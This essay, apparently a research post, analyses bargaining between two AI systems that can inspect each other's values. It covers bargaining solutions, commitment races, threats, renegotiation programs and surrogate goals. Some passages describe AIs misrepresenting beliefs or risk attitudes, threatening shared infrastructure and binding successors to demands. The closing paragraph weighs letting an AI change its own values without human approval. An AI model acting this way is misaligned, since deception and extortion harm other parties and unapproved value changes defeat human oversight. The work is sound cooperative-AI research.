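A's developer avoids much of this difficulty. It knows which weights it is running and which records it has kept, and it can question as many copies of A as it likes without A knowing which conversation matters. It still has to deal with unstable preferences, hidden aims and the possibility that apparent caution is a bias. A system that builds its own successor is in much the same position. It can watch the successor from the start but may not fully understand what the training has produced.

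The developer can also run experiments that B couldn't run without the developer's data and methods and enough computing power. The cause test depends on what A's utility function would have been if nobody had responded to its values. If A went through practice negotiations, the developer could train a second version without them and compare how the two choose between gambles. This comparison is close to what the test requires, but it would be expensive and wouldn't settle every case, since chance differences in training might also affect the result.

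In *AuditBench*, the best tools needed no access to weights, so a rival that could question A freely might be nearly as good as a developer at finding some hidden behaviours. The rival would find it harder to confirm that it has the right system and that system's whole history. The developer knows this but may not want to share it. If the comparison showed that practice negotiations had made A bolder, publishing the result would make A lose up to 16.7 units.

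An outside auditor that both sides trusted could examine the records and report only the utility function that the bargaining rule should use. Each developer would have to give the auditor access to its training data and weights, and the auditor would need to be able to tell if something was missing. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually reduce how much the developers had to disclose, and therefore how much they had to trust the auditor.

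For now, B can't reasonably treat a lack of proof about a system's history as a bad sign, because even a developer with nothing to hide would struggle to prove how a large model acquired its values.

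## Choosing a split when both utility functions are known

Even if these obstacles disappeared and A and B could each read the other's original utility function perfectly, they would still have to agree on a bargaining solution. Four rules that people have seriously defended give A different shares of the 100 units: 25, 33.3, 38.2 and 50.

### Four rules and four splits

To compare the rules, we scale each utility function so that failing to reach a deal has utility 0 and receiving the whole stock has utility 1. If A receives a fraction t of the stock, its scaled utility is √t and B's is 1 − t.

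One rule maximises the sum of the scaled utilities, √t + 1 − t. The slope of this sum is 1/(2√t) − 1, which is zero when √t is 1/2, so A gets a quarter of the stock. Giving A more than that would lower B's scaled utility by more than it raised A's. The Nash solution maximises the product of the scaled utilities instead and gives A a third.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its best possible outcome, so √t must equal 1 − t. Substituting s for √t gives s² + s − 1 = 0. The positive solution is s ≈ 0.618, so t ≈ 0.382. Equal division gives each side half the units.

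| Rule | A's units | B's units | A's scaled utility | B's scaled utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of scaled utilities | 25 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Nash | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 38.2 | 61.8 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Equal division of units | 50 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

All four splits are efficient. A will prefer the rules at the bottom of the table and B those at the top.

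### The assumptions behind each rule

Adding A's utility to B's only makes sense if the two can be compared. The scaling makes them comparable by assuming that the difference between getting nothing and getting everything matters equally to both. Without it, the split depends on the arbitrary scale of each utility function. For example, maximizing the unscaled sum √x + (100 − x) gives A a quarter of one unit. Kıbrıs also describes an *egalitarian* rule, which gives both sides the same gain in utility. With the same unscaled functions, this rule gives A 90.5 units.

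The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for maximising a sum of utilities. He showed that if a group chooses among gambles as consistently as a rational individual would, and is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it must be maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. His theorem doesn't determine the weights. Maximising a sum also doesn't always determine a split. If A's utility were also a straight line, every division of the stock would have the same total.

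The Nash solution is scale-invariant, so it needs no comparison between the two agents' utilities, but it does require contraction independence. Suppose A has room for only 40 units. The original Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky splits are both still possible, and the Nash solution still gives A 33.3. But A's best outcome is now 40 units, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum utility, leaves A with only 23.4. If the agents maximise the sum of their scaled utilities, the same limit raises A's share from 25 to 40, because A's scaled utility now rises from 0 to 1 over fewer units and each unit counts for more. It is hard to see why a limit on A's storage space should have either effect.

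Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that the Nash solution can leave one agent worse off when the other becomes more efficient. Suppose that A's utility is the amount of work it completes. Its first 25 units let it do three quarters of the work, and it would need the other 75 to do the rest. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give A 25 units and B 75. Then A finds a better method and can finish everything with 30 units. The Nash solution now gives A 30, so B loses 5 units. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B's share rises to 76.9. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with *individual monotonicity*, under which an agent should not end up worse off if new options appear and the other side's best outcome stays the same.

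Equal division uses neither condition, because it counts units and ignores utilities. A rule based only on utilities can't easily ignore their curvature. Kıbrıs reports a theorem by Lloyd Shapley (1969) about rules for two agents that use only utilities and give the same result under any change to the utility functions that preserves each agent's rankings. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, such a rule must either always favour one agent completely or always select disagreement. The theorem doesn't apply to equal division, which also uses a physical fact, the number of units. Lying about risk therefore can't change the split, but B can object that A gets little from its last few units, and with several goods an equal share of each can be wasteful.

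### Letting a procedure choose the rule

A and B could ask where self-interested bargaining would lead, instead of debating which conditions are fair. Kıbrıs describes several attempts to answer this. In a game that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, two players take turns making offers, and both lose something when agreement is delayed. As the players become more patient, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

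Eric van Damme (1986) considered a game in which each side names a bargaining solution. If the two solutions conflict, neither side may have more than its own solution would give it, and both solutions are applied again to the deals that remain. Suppose A names Kalai-Smorodinsky and B names Nash. A may then have at most 38.2 units and B at most 66.7. The Nash solution still gives A 33.3, by contraction independence. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on each side's best outcome, which these limits change, so it now gives A only 35.6. After another round it gives A 34.4, and this amount keeps falling towards 33.3. Van Damme showed that for a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both sides to name Nash.

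This is a good argument for the Nash solution if A has already agreed to van Damme's game. But Hervé Moulin designed a different game that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and A could propose that one. The two systems would then be arguing about which game to play instead of which solution to use, with the same units at stake.

### Learning agents that disagree about fairness

Disagreement about fairness can ruin cooperation even between agents that know each other's values. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained programs separately and then had them play together with full knowledge of each other's rewards. In the simplest game, two players each pick one of two options and get nothing unless they match. Matching on the first option gives them 4 and 1, and matching on the second gives them 2 each. The first has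 the larger sum, the second is more equal, and a coin toss between them has the largest product of expected payoffs.

In a more complex game, the players collect coins that appear on a grid. They can collect a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one of them gains more from it. A disagreement coin rewards only the player of its colour. Their total reward is largest if they always collect cooperation coins. Under a standard that also penalises inequality, the player who gains less from cooperation coins can take some disagreement coins without retaliation.

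The researchers trained each agent to follow one of these two standards and to punish partners that departed from it. They scored each pair from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best result by either standard. Pairs that both maximised the total scored 0.82, and pairs that both penalised inequality scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12, but 0.92 when the two agents swapped standards, probably because each agent's standard then favoured its partner. So a difference in standards may do little harm unless each side holds the one that favours it, as A and B do. Some agents also mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

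Stastny and colleagues then built flexible agents that accepted either standard. Before punishing its partner, a flexible agent checked whether the partner was merely following the other standard, and if so, it chose again between the two. Replacing one member of the failing pair with a flexible agent raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which member they replaced. However, a flexible agent will end up following an inflexible partner's standard. This makes flexible agents easier to exploit, so each side would prefer the other to be flexible.

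These agents were small programs, and the researchers assigned their standards. The researchers call shared knowledge of rewards an unrealistic assumption of the experiment, but AI systems that can read each other's original utility functions would have that knowledge. In games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated.

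The near-even splits that Miceli-Barone and colleagues' language models reached are a similar case, because the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and equal division of the gain all recommend an even split when both utilities are linear.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for an option between giving in and refusing. In his example, agents A and B get 8 points each without a deal, and A thinks that 12 each would be fair. If B demands 14 and offers A 9, A should refuse, since otherwise everyone would make the same demand. But if B sincerely believes that the fair deal is 13 for itself and 11 for A, Yudkowsky suggested that they might settle on 11 for B and 10 for A. Both then do better than with no deal, and B still gets less than 12, so it gains nothing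 from its different idea of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalised the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

The 2013 post didn't say how to reach such an outcome if the only available offer is 13 and 11. One commenter suggested accepting it 80% of the time. The opponent then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, which is no more than it would get from the deal the first agent thinks fair. *Ultimatum game* uses a slightly lower probability, so that a less generous offer leaves the proposer slightly worse off.

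Suppose A considers the Kalai-Smorodinsky split fair, which gives B 61.8 units, but B offers the Nash split, which gives B 66.7. If A accepts with a probability just under 61.8/66.7, or about 0.93, B expects just under 61.8 units and gains nothing from its low offer. They lose about one deal in fourteen. If A thought equal division fair and B offered A only the 25 units it gets under the split that maximizes the sum of utilities, A would accept two thirds of the time, and they would lose one deal in three.

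The calculation depends on how much B values the extra units, so A needs to know B's true utility function. Suppose A thinks an even split of the 100 units is fair, which it can decide without knowing anyone's utilities. B offers 33.3 units and keeps 66.7. B's true utility equals its number of units, so A should accept just under 50/66.7, or 75%, of the time. But if B has convinced A that its utility is the square root of its units, A will compare √50 with √66.7 and accept 87% of the time. B then expects 57.7 units instead of 50. B could raise this to about 70 by offering A next to nothing.

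In the earlier sections, an agent gained by pretending to be less averse to risk than it was. Here B gains by pretending to be more averse, because A then underestimates what B has to gain from a larger share. Reading each other's original utility functions prevents both lies, and Kokotajlo had this use in mind for mind-reading technology.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong proposed a less wasteful outcome in which each side receives what the other thinks it deserves. B thinks A should have 33.3 units and A thinks B should have 61.8, so they leave 4.9 units unused. B does as well as when A accepts 93% of the time, and A does better because it never loses the deal. But other commenters pointed out that A's opinion now affects only B's share. A would lose nothing by deciding that B deserved less, so it could threaten to do so. When A refuses an offer, by contrast, it gives up its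 own share too.

Shlomi suggested a similar compromise under Udell's post, with a small deduction from each side's share. He guessed that most solutions people devise in good faith are similar enough that agents using different ones would waste little. Two more rules in Kıbrıs's survey support his guess. One chooses the outcome at which the area representing outcomes A would prefer equals the area representing outcomes B would prefer, and gives A 35.5 units. The other, by Perles and Maschler, starts each side at its best outcome and makes them concede in matching steps, which gives A 39.7. But maximising the sum of utilities and dividing equally still give results that differ by 25 units, and A and B can each argue in good faith for the one they prefer.

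### Whether this only joins the contest over terms

Udell recommended committing to a fair split partly to prevent a race in which each side tries to bind itself to favourable terms first. Another commenter, Dagon, replied that this "doesn't head off a commitment race, it just tries to win it". If B has already committed to a split that A dislikes, A's commitment only prevents a trade that would help both. Dagon also asked why A should stop at a fair share, since A could announce that it expects more if B adjusts its offers to whatever A will accept.

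Shlomi answered that an opponent who reasons like A will probably make the same choice as A. Suppose they are dividing $10 and A insists on at least $8. This mostly makes the opponent more likely to insist on $8 too, rather than to give in, and each will then expect only the $2 that the other thinks it deserves. If A insists on a fair share instead, the opponent is more likely to do the same. Shlomi added that fair bargaining is a good norm to establish because it lets people trade easily while discouraging extortion.

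Dagon did not accept the premise that the opponent reasons similarly. Humans' later decisions would not influence an alien that had decided long ago to offer every human $2 out of $10. If the humans had committed to refuse that offer, both sides would get nothing.

Readers of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which explains the method for everyday use, raised the same objection, asking why a responder shouldn't publish a greedier schedule. For example, the responder could accept with a probability equal to the square of the share it was offered. The proposer would then do best to offer two thirds of the $10, but the responder would accept only 44% of the time and expect $2.96, less than it would get from an even split. A better-designed schedule could avoid this loss, but it would amount to an ordinary demand by whoever committed first. The post also describes how the head of a risk analytics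 team used the method. They told their boss that if their performance rating was average, there would be a 90% chance they would stay. The rating was average, and a roll of a ten-sided die came out in favour of staying. The boss didn't see the roll, but two AI systems would want one that both could check.

Shlomi's argument is strongest for two copies of the same system, because their decisions are likely to match. It is weaker for systems from rival developers. Knowing each other's utility functions does little to strengthen it, because agents with the same utility function can still reason differently about bargaining. Each system would also have to read how the other makes decisions, including whether it has already committed to a demand.

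### Different beliefs

A and B can also disagree about facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two parties who build a machine to act for both of them and who make different predictions about what it will observe. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

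If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. Each values the whole cake at 30, and Alice is 90% sure the robot will see red, while Bob is 90% sure it will see green. So if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They have in effect made a bet that both expect to win. No robot that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights can give both of them an expected utility this high.

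Critch proved that an efficient machine has to change the weights as it learns. After observing o, it must choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁ + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that each party's beliefs gave to what the machine has observed, and E₁ and E₂ are the utilities each party now expects from the action. (If the machine's earlier actions affect what it observes, the probabilities are conditional on those actions.) If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, Alice's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's. The machine shifts weight toward the party whose beliefs better predicted what it observed. When the parties share the same beliefs, the weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

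Suppose an upcoming engineering test won't affect the value of computing power. A thinks the test has a 75% chance of success, and B thinks it has a 25% chance. Weights that would give A 33.3 units if A and B agreed on the odds now give A all 100 if the test succeeds and 3.7 if it fails. Based on their own beliefs, A expects a utility of 7.98 instead of 5.77, and B expects 72.2 units instead of 66.7. They would miss this deal if they could read each other's utility functions but not each other's beliefs.

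Critch assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and has already taken them into account. In practice, A should ask why B is so sure the test will fail, since B may have information that A lacks. B might then want something in return for sharing it. Value reading was meant to stop the two sides from misreporting their values, but either could still gain by misreporting its beliefs. A system might also change its own beliefs before anyone inspected them. Efficiency doesn't determine the starting weights w₁ and w₂, because a machine that serves only one party is also efficient. A and B would still have to bargain over the weights.

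### Cases that never arose

Shlomi mentioned a further problem with negotiations that might not take place. An agent may accept poor terms in one negotiation in return for good terms in another. If both take place, each side can see whether the other keeps its part. If only one does, they have to judge that one partly by what would have happened in the other.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether A and B will divide 100 units of computing power or 100 units of storage. A values each unit of computing power at 3 and each unit of storage at 1, while B values storage at 3 and computing power at 1. If they agree to split either good evenly, each has an expected utility of 100. Both do better if they agree before the toss that A will get all 100 units if the good is computing power and B will get them all if it is storage, because each then has an expected utility of 150.

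If the coin comes up for computing power, B has to accept nothing. This is fair only if A would have accepted nothing had the coin come up for storage. B can't check that by watching A, because the storage never arrived. B can't tell from A's utility function either, because it shows that A values storage a little. Once the coin had come up for storage, A would have had a reason to break the agreement and ask for half.

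The problem is worse if the two never spoke before the toss. A could argue that they would obviously have made this agreement and that B should honour it. The argument has some merit, but A could justify almost any demand this way by describing an imaginary case in which A would have been equally generous to B. To test that claim, B would need to run A's program on the imaginary case. They might also disagree about how likely that case had been.

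## Threats, commitments and the disagreement point

So far, A and B have been left with nothing if they fail to agree, but one side may be able to make failure worse than that. Suppose A, like B, now values every unit equally, so the Nash solution gives each of them 50 units. A can disrupt a network that both use, in which case A would lose 10 units' worth of work and B would lose 30. If A binds itself to do this unless they reach a deal, disagreement leaves A with −10 and B with −30. The Nash solution then maximises (x + 10) × (130 − x), where x is A's share, and that share rises from 50 units to 60.

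A has changed only the disagreement point. It has not lied about its values or changed them, so even if B reads A's whole history, it will find nothing for the as-if-unmodified rule to correct.

### How threats change the split

If carrying out the threats would make A lose a units and B lose b units, the Nash solution gives A 50 + (b − a)/2. A threat therefore increases the share of the side that makes it whenever it would hurt the other side more. This doesn't depend on linear utilities. With its usual function, √x, A could raise its share from 33.3 units to 43.3 with a threat that would make B lose 30 units and A lose none.

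Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover threats. Each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail. Each then learns the other's choice and demands a certain utility. If some deal can satisfy both demands, each side gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both carry out their threats, because Nash assumed that something forces them to.

Suppose B has a threat of its own, which would cost B 5 and A 15. The table shows the units A receives.

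| | B makes no threat | B threatens |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 50 | 45 |
| A threatens | 60 | 55 |

Each side does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten. A gets 55 units and B gets 45, and neither has to carry out its threat.

Later work has examined the assumptions behind this result. The second stage of Nash's game has many equilibria, and in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) develop a suggestion of Nash's for choosing among them. They also find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) let the players take turns making offers, and also study a version in which the players can't commit to their threats. Both versions give different results from the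 standard models unless the players satisfy further assumptions, which Houba and Bolt think the standard analysis made implicitly.

The gain from a threat also depends on the bargaining solution. If only A threatens, A gets 54.2 units under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead of 60, because each side's best possible outcome is still the whole stock. Equal division does not depend on the disagreement point, so A gets 50 units with or without the threat.

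### Reading values to find a threat

To choose a good threat, A has to know what would hurt B. Suppose A can disrupt any one of three services. Disrupting any of them would lower A's utility by 10 units, and would lower B's by 12, 15 or 30, depending on the service. A gains 4.5 units on average if it picks the service to threaten at random, but 10 if it can read B's utility function and pick the third. B might therefore want to hide its values even if it has never misstated them, and conditional disclosure would protect B only if A also promised not to use what it learned to choose threats.

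But B can read A's values too, and can see that A would lose 10 units by carrying out the threat after the talks failed. Unless A has bound itself to attack, B can refuse its demand and expect no attack. If A rewrites its values so that it wants to carry out the threat, B can apply the as-if-unmodified rule and still refuse. The rule would not cover a contract or a program that triggers the attack automatically, because either would bind A without changing its utility function.

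A might also have a genuine reason to carry out its threat. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* considers an extortionist with twenty targets, one of whom resists. Punishing that one shows the other nineteen that the threat is real. If each of them then gave up 10 extra units, A would lose 10 units by punishing and gain 190. B would see from A's original utility function that the threat was credible.

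The future matters to B as well. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in encourages others to make threats, so meeting a demand for $10,000 may cost the victim much more than that. By contrast, making an ordinary deal encourages others to offer trades that benefit both sides.

A and B could agree to ignore threats and use the disagreement point they would have had if neither had made any, which is zero for each. They would then have to decide which actions count as threats. A might say it had planned to shut down the network for maintenance anyway. To check this, B would have to work out what A would have done without the negotiation. The cause test raises the same difficulty about values, and A's utility function alone can't settle it.

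### The race to commit first

A bargainer that can bind itself, like the agent that could not accept less than 80 units, may not need to threaten any damage. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when both sides can bind themselves.

Kokotajlo uses "consequentialist" in a narrow sense, for an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, even if someone made them worse on purpose. It will threaten anyone who might give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it has its reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver can win by being the first to throw out the steering wheel.

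This gives both sides a reason to commit before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other. Kokotajlo expects the problem to be worse for AGIs than for people. An AGI could make a lasting commitment by altering its code, and others could verify that commitment more easily. The AGI might also be harder to retaliate against. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat, which was lucky for everyone.

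A bargainer that follows the as-if-unmodified rule is not a consequentialist in this sense, because it considers how the other side acquired its values. But the rule concerns changed values, and a race can begin without anyone's values changing. For example, an agent can keep its original utility function and build a successor that rejects any offer below 60 units.

### Why a short delay is enough

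A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but need time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has.

Suppose A and B are in this position, still with linear utilities. Each can bind its successor to 60 units or wait. If neither binds, they split the stock evenly.

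| | B waits | B binds to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 60 |
| A binds to 60 | A 60, B 40 | Both get nothing |

If A could see B's choice at once, A would never bind after B had, because it would get 40 units by not binding and nothing by binding. With a delay, A has to guess, and binding gives A more on average if the chance that B will bind is below 20%. If A and B each think the other's chance of binding is below 20%, both bind and get nothing.

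Two AI systems can read each other's utility functions and still make incompatible commitments. Each correctly sees that the other prefers 40 units to nothing, and concludes that the other will give way. To avoid a clash, each also needs to know whether the other has just made a commitment, and even a complete history doesn't help if it arrives a minute late. The delay in mind-reading that Kokotajlo allowed for in his exchange with Shlomi is therefore enough to cause a clash.

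Shortening the delay may not help much. Suppose verification takes one minute, and each AI binds its successor at a random moment within an hour unless it has already seen the other do so. They clash about 3% of the time. But each wants to be first, so both have reason to act sooner. If both act at a random moment within the first ten minutes, they clash 19% of the time, and if both act within the first minute, they always clash.

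An AI might choose not to read anything about the other before it commits. Kokotajlo explains that committing "first" depends more on what each agent knows when it decides than on clock time. If A reads that B has committed, A will want to give in. If A binds its successor before reading anything about B, B's commitment can't influence that decision. So AIs that can read each other better may still not do so before they commit.

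Each AI could instead make its demand revocable by asking for 60 units unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would be enough. If B knows that A will back down, B can bind itself to a high demand and get it. A may foresee this and keep its own demand unconditional.

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky argued that commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when they meet a committed opponent. If B followed his method and accepted unfair demands only some of the time, A would have no reason to bind itself. Kokotajlo agreed that rational agents would probably cope, but was not confident that the AGIs people build would be rational in this way. Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory.

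### Programs that read each other

A and B might do better if they could read not only each other's values but also each other's policies, meaning what each will do in response to the other. Game theorists study this with *program games*, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code before it acts. In 1984, the economist Preston McAfee described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. The program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

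This works because both players have the same program in mind. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how bargainers can still fail. In its example, two people's AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. Without an agreement, both get nothing.

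Each person might expect the other to submit a program that demands its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that always insists on its own owner's choice. The best reply is a program that always insists. If both people reason this way, both programs insist and the meeting doesn't happen. Each program can read the other perfectly, but neither has an instruction that would let it compromise, because each person chose a program based on a wrong guess about what the other would submit.

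The bound successors of A and B are in the same position. They can read each other's code and see that both demand 60 units, but their instructions don't allow them to respond.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The successors could carry an instruction for what to do if their demands conflict. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced a general form of this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were, and makes at least one better off in some cases. It is "safe" because nobody has to estimate how the original bargaining would have gone.

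DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties that would otherwise fight over territory. The parties could instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. The stronger side keeps its advantage, and both avoid the losses from fighting.

DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from *renegotiation programs*. For A, the program would work like this:

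1. Start with a default program, which demands 60 units.
2. Check whether B's program can also renegotiate. If it can't, follow the default.
3. If it can, work out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults.
4. If that outcome is wasteful, propose a particular alternative that is at least as good for both sides.
5. If B's program proposes the same alternative, carry it out. Otherwise, follow the default.

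The table shows what happens when both defaults demand 60 units.

| Instructions in the two successors | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can renegotiate | 0 | 0 |
| Only A's can renegotiate | 0 | 0 |
| Both can, and both propose an even split | 50 | 50 |
| Both can, and each proposes 55 for its own side and 45 for the other | 0 | 0 |

Including the instruction doesn't weaken A's position, since A still demands 60 units from a partner that can't renegotiate. But the disagreement about fairness returns in the fourth row. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already pointed out that agents may have to bargain over which improvement to adopt.

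To reduce this problem, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. Suppose A's program accepts any outcome that gives B no more than 45 units, and B's program accepts any that gives A no more than 45. The best outcome in both sets gives each side 45 and leaves 10 units unused. As with Armstrong's similar compromise, A loses nothing by lowering B's limit, unless B's program responds by lowering A's.

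They can therefore prove only a more modest result, that under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to a minimum, which is the lowest utility that player would get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the minimum is 1 for each person, so the meeting takes place. For A and B, the efficient outcomes include either side getting all 100 units, so the minimum is zero for each, which is what they get from a clash anyway. The minimum would be 40 each if something ruled out splits more uneven than 60 to 40. The guarantee is also useful when a clash would be worse than nothing. If A and B had both made the threats in the first table, failure would leave them at −25 and −35, and renegotiation would bring both back to at least zero.

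### When a safety net encourages higher demands

A larger guarantee could make the bargainers more aggressive. Suppose both successors can fall back on 40 units each when their demands of 60 conflict. This saves each side 40 units compared with a clash, but it also makes binding safe. If A binds, it gets 60 units when B waits and 40 when B binds. If A waits, it gets 50 when B waits and 40 when B binds. Binding is never worse and sometimes better, so both sides bind and each gets 40.

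Without the fallback, in one equilibrium each side binds itself 20% of the time and has an expected payoff of 48 units. The fallback reduces the loss from each clash, but it leaves both sides worse off than in that equilibrium because they then always clash, rather than occasionally.

The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this a moral hazard and considers two conditions that might prevent it. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to take part in the improvement. *Foreknowledge independence* requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if it had known about that refusal before setting them. If A binds its successor to demand 60 units only because it expects a fallback, it can meet the first condition, since the successor demands 60 from everyone. It fails the second, because A would have been more cautious if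 it had known that B would refuse. The Center has not settled which condition is necessary.

The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues also assumes that no player expects others to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. They argue that this is plausible because the programs would have little reason to treat a renegotiator worse than its default. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a possible exception. An agent that fears exploitation might ignore the details of its partner's program, consider only whether the partner uses safe Pareto improvements, and demand more from partners that do.

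The players in this framework choose their programs at the same time, know each other's utilities, and can verify exactly how the other's program would have responded to different code. Reading each other's utility functions gives them only the knowledge of utilities. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave to future work games with private information about utilities and games in which one side moves first.

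The delay between commitment and verification matters less if both successors already contain the renegotiation instruction. If A has bound its successor to 60 units without that instruction, A can't add it after discovering the clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk is therefore concerned that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might make crude commitments early that rule out later improvements. It plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments, and says the models it has tried informally mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements.

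### Improvements that need no code-reading

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can check by watching what happens. In their main example, two countries dispute part of a seaway. Each can claim it by making an announcement or by sending its navy. They agree to write down their choices first and then carry out a lottery that depends on what both wrote. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the two countries. In the second row, the value for the country that sends its navy is listed first.

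| What the countries choose | Acting directly | Writing it down first |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each number in the last column is 0.6 times the original number, plus 2. (The paper gives −5.5 for the last row, which doesn't fit its formula. An even chance of the worst outcome and of both countries announcing gives −4.) The lotteries can do better than direct action because they sometimes let one country claim the whole seaway, which neither would dare to try by default.

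The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so the paper game is the original game on a different scale. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the countries will therefore make the same choices in both. The result is then at least as good for each country as it would have been in the original game, whatever they choose. The countries need accurate utilities, including attitudes to risk, to set up the lotteries, but they don't need to read each other's code. If one country has misstated its values, the paper game won't be a rescaled version of the original.

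This method can't help A and B with the clash over 60 units. When only one side binds itself, the split is already efficient, so the new scale would have to leave A's values of 60 and 40 unchanged. A linear change of scale that leaves two values unchanged does the same to every other value, including the zero from a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the method fails in this way for all two-player games with at least two such efficient outcomes.

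If players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can promise to act on that information together. For example, A and B could promise to split the units evenly whenever both would have demanded 60. An improvement of this kind exists whenever the default game could end wastefully, but it again requires each side to know the other's policy.

### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is a goal that an agent adopts so that others direct threats at something harmless. Suppose B expects A to threaten the network, and that A would lose 10 units and B 30 if A carried out the threat. B builds a successor that also dislikes a pointless calculation as much as losing 30 units. Running the calculation takes 9.8 units of computing power.

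A can now threaten to run the calculation instead of disrupting the network. The threat is just as effective, but A loses only 9.8 units by carrying it out, instead of 10, so the Nash solution gives A 60.1 units instead of 60. If the talks fail and A carries out the threat, the successor's utility falls sharply, but the calculation causes no loss under B's original utility function. B gives up 0.1 units in each successful negotiation and avoids losing 30 in each failure, so the surrogate goal is worthwhile if more than about one negotiation in 300 fails.

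The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an approximate safe Pareto improvement. It depends on the successor being as willing to concede to the new threat as B was to the old one. If the successor disliked the calculation only as much as losing 20 units, A would get 55.1 units by threatening to run it, and would go back to threatening the network.

But a surrogate goal is a deliberate change of values made because of how others will behave in bargaining, so it fails the motive and cause tests. It also fails the date test if B adopted it after the fixed date. If A counted only B's original values, it would conclude that B doesn't mind the calculation and that threatening to run it would reduce A's own share to 45.1 units. A would then threaten the network instead, and B's precaution would be useless. If everyone followed a blanket as-if-unmodified rule, nobody would have a reason to adopt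 a surrogate goal, and failed negotiations would do more damage.

The rule therefore needs an exception that still excludes ordinary strategic changes. A could respect a change in B's values whenever A does at least as well as it would have against an unchanged B. The surrogate goal passes this test, since A gets 60.1 units instead of 60. A change from √x to x fails, because it leaves the other side with 50 units instead of 66.7. To apply the test, A has to read B's original utility function to work out what A would have received, and B's current one to check whether B's successor really cares about the calculation.

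The Center on Long-Term Risk reports an argument that surrogate goals work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. A successor that already has the surrogate goal will set its demands carefully, because it wants to avoid the threatened calculation. If B sets the demands first, it can demand more, because it knows that threats will soon target something it doesn't care about. A would then be worse off and would have reason to ignore the surrogate goal.

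Well-meant safety rules could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center imagines that developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, and that a war between AIs then kills everyone who could give that approval. It suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans.

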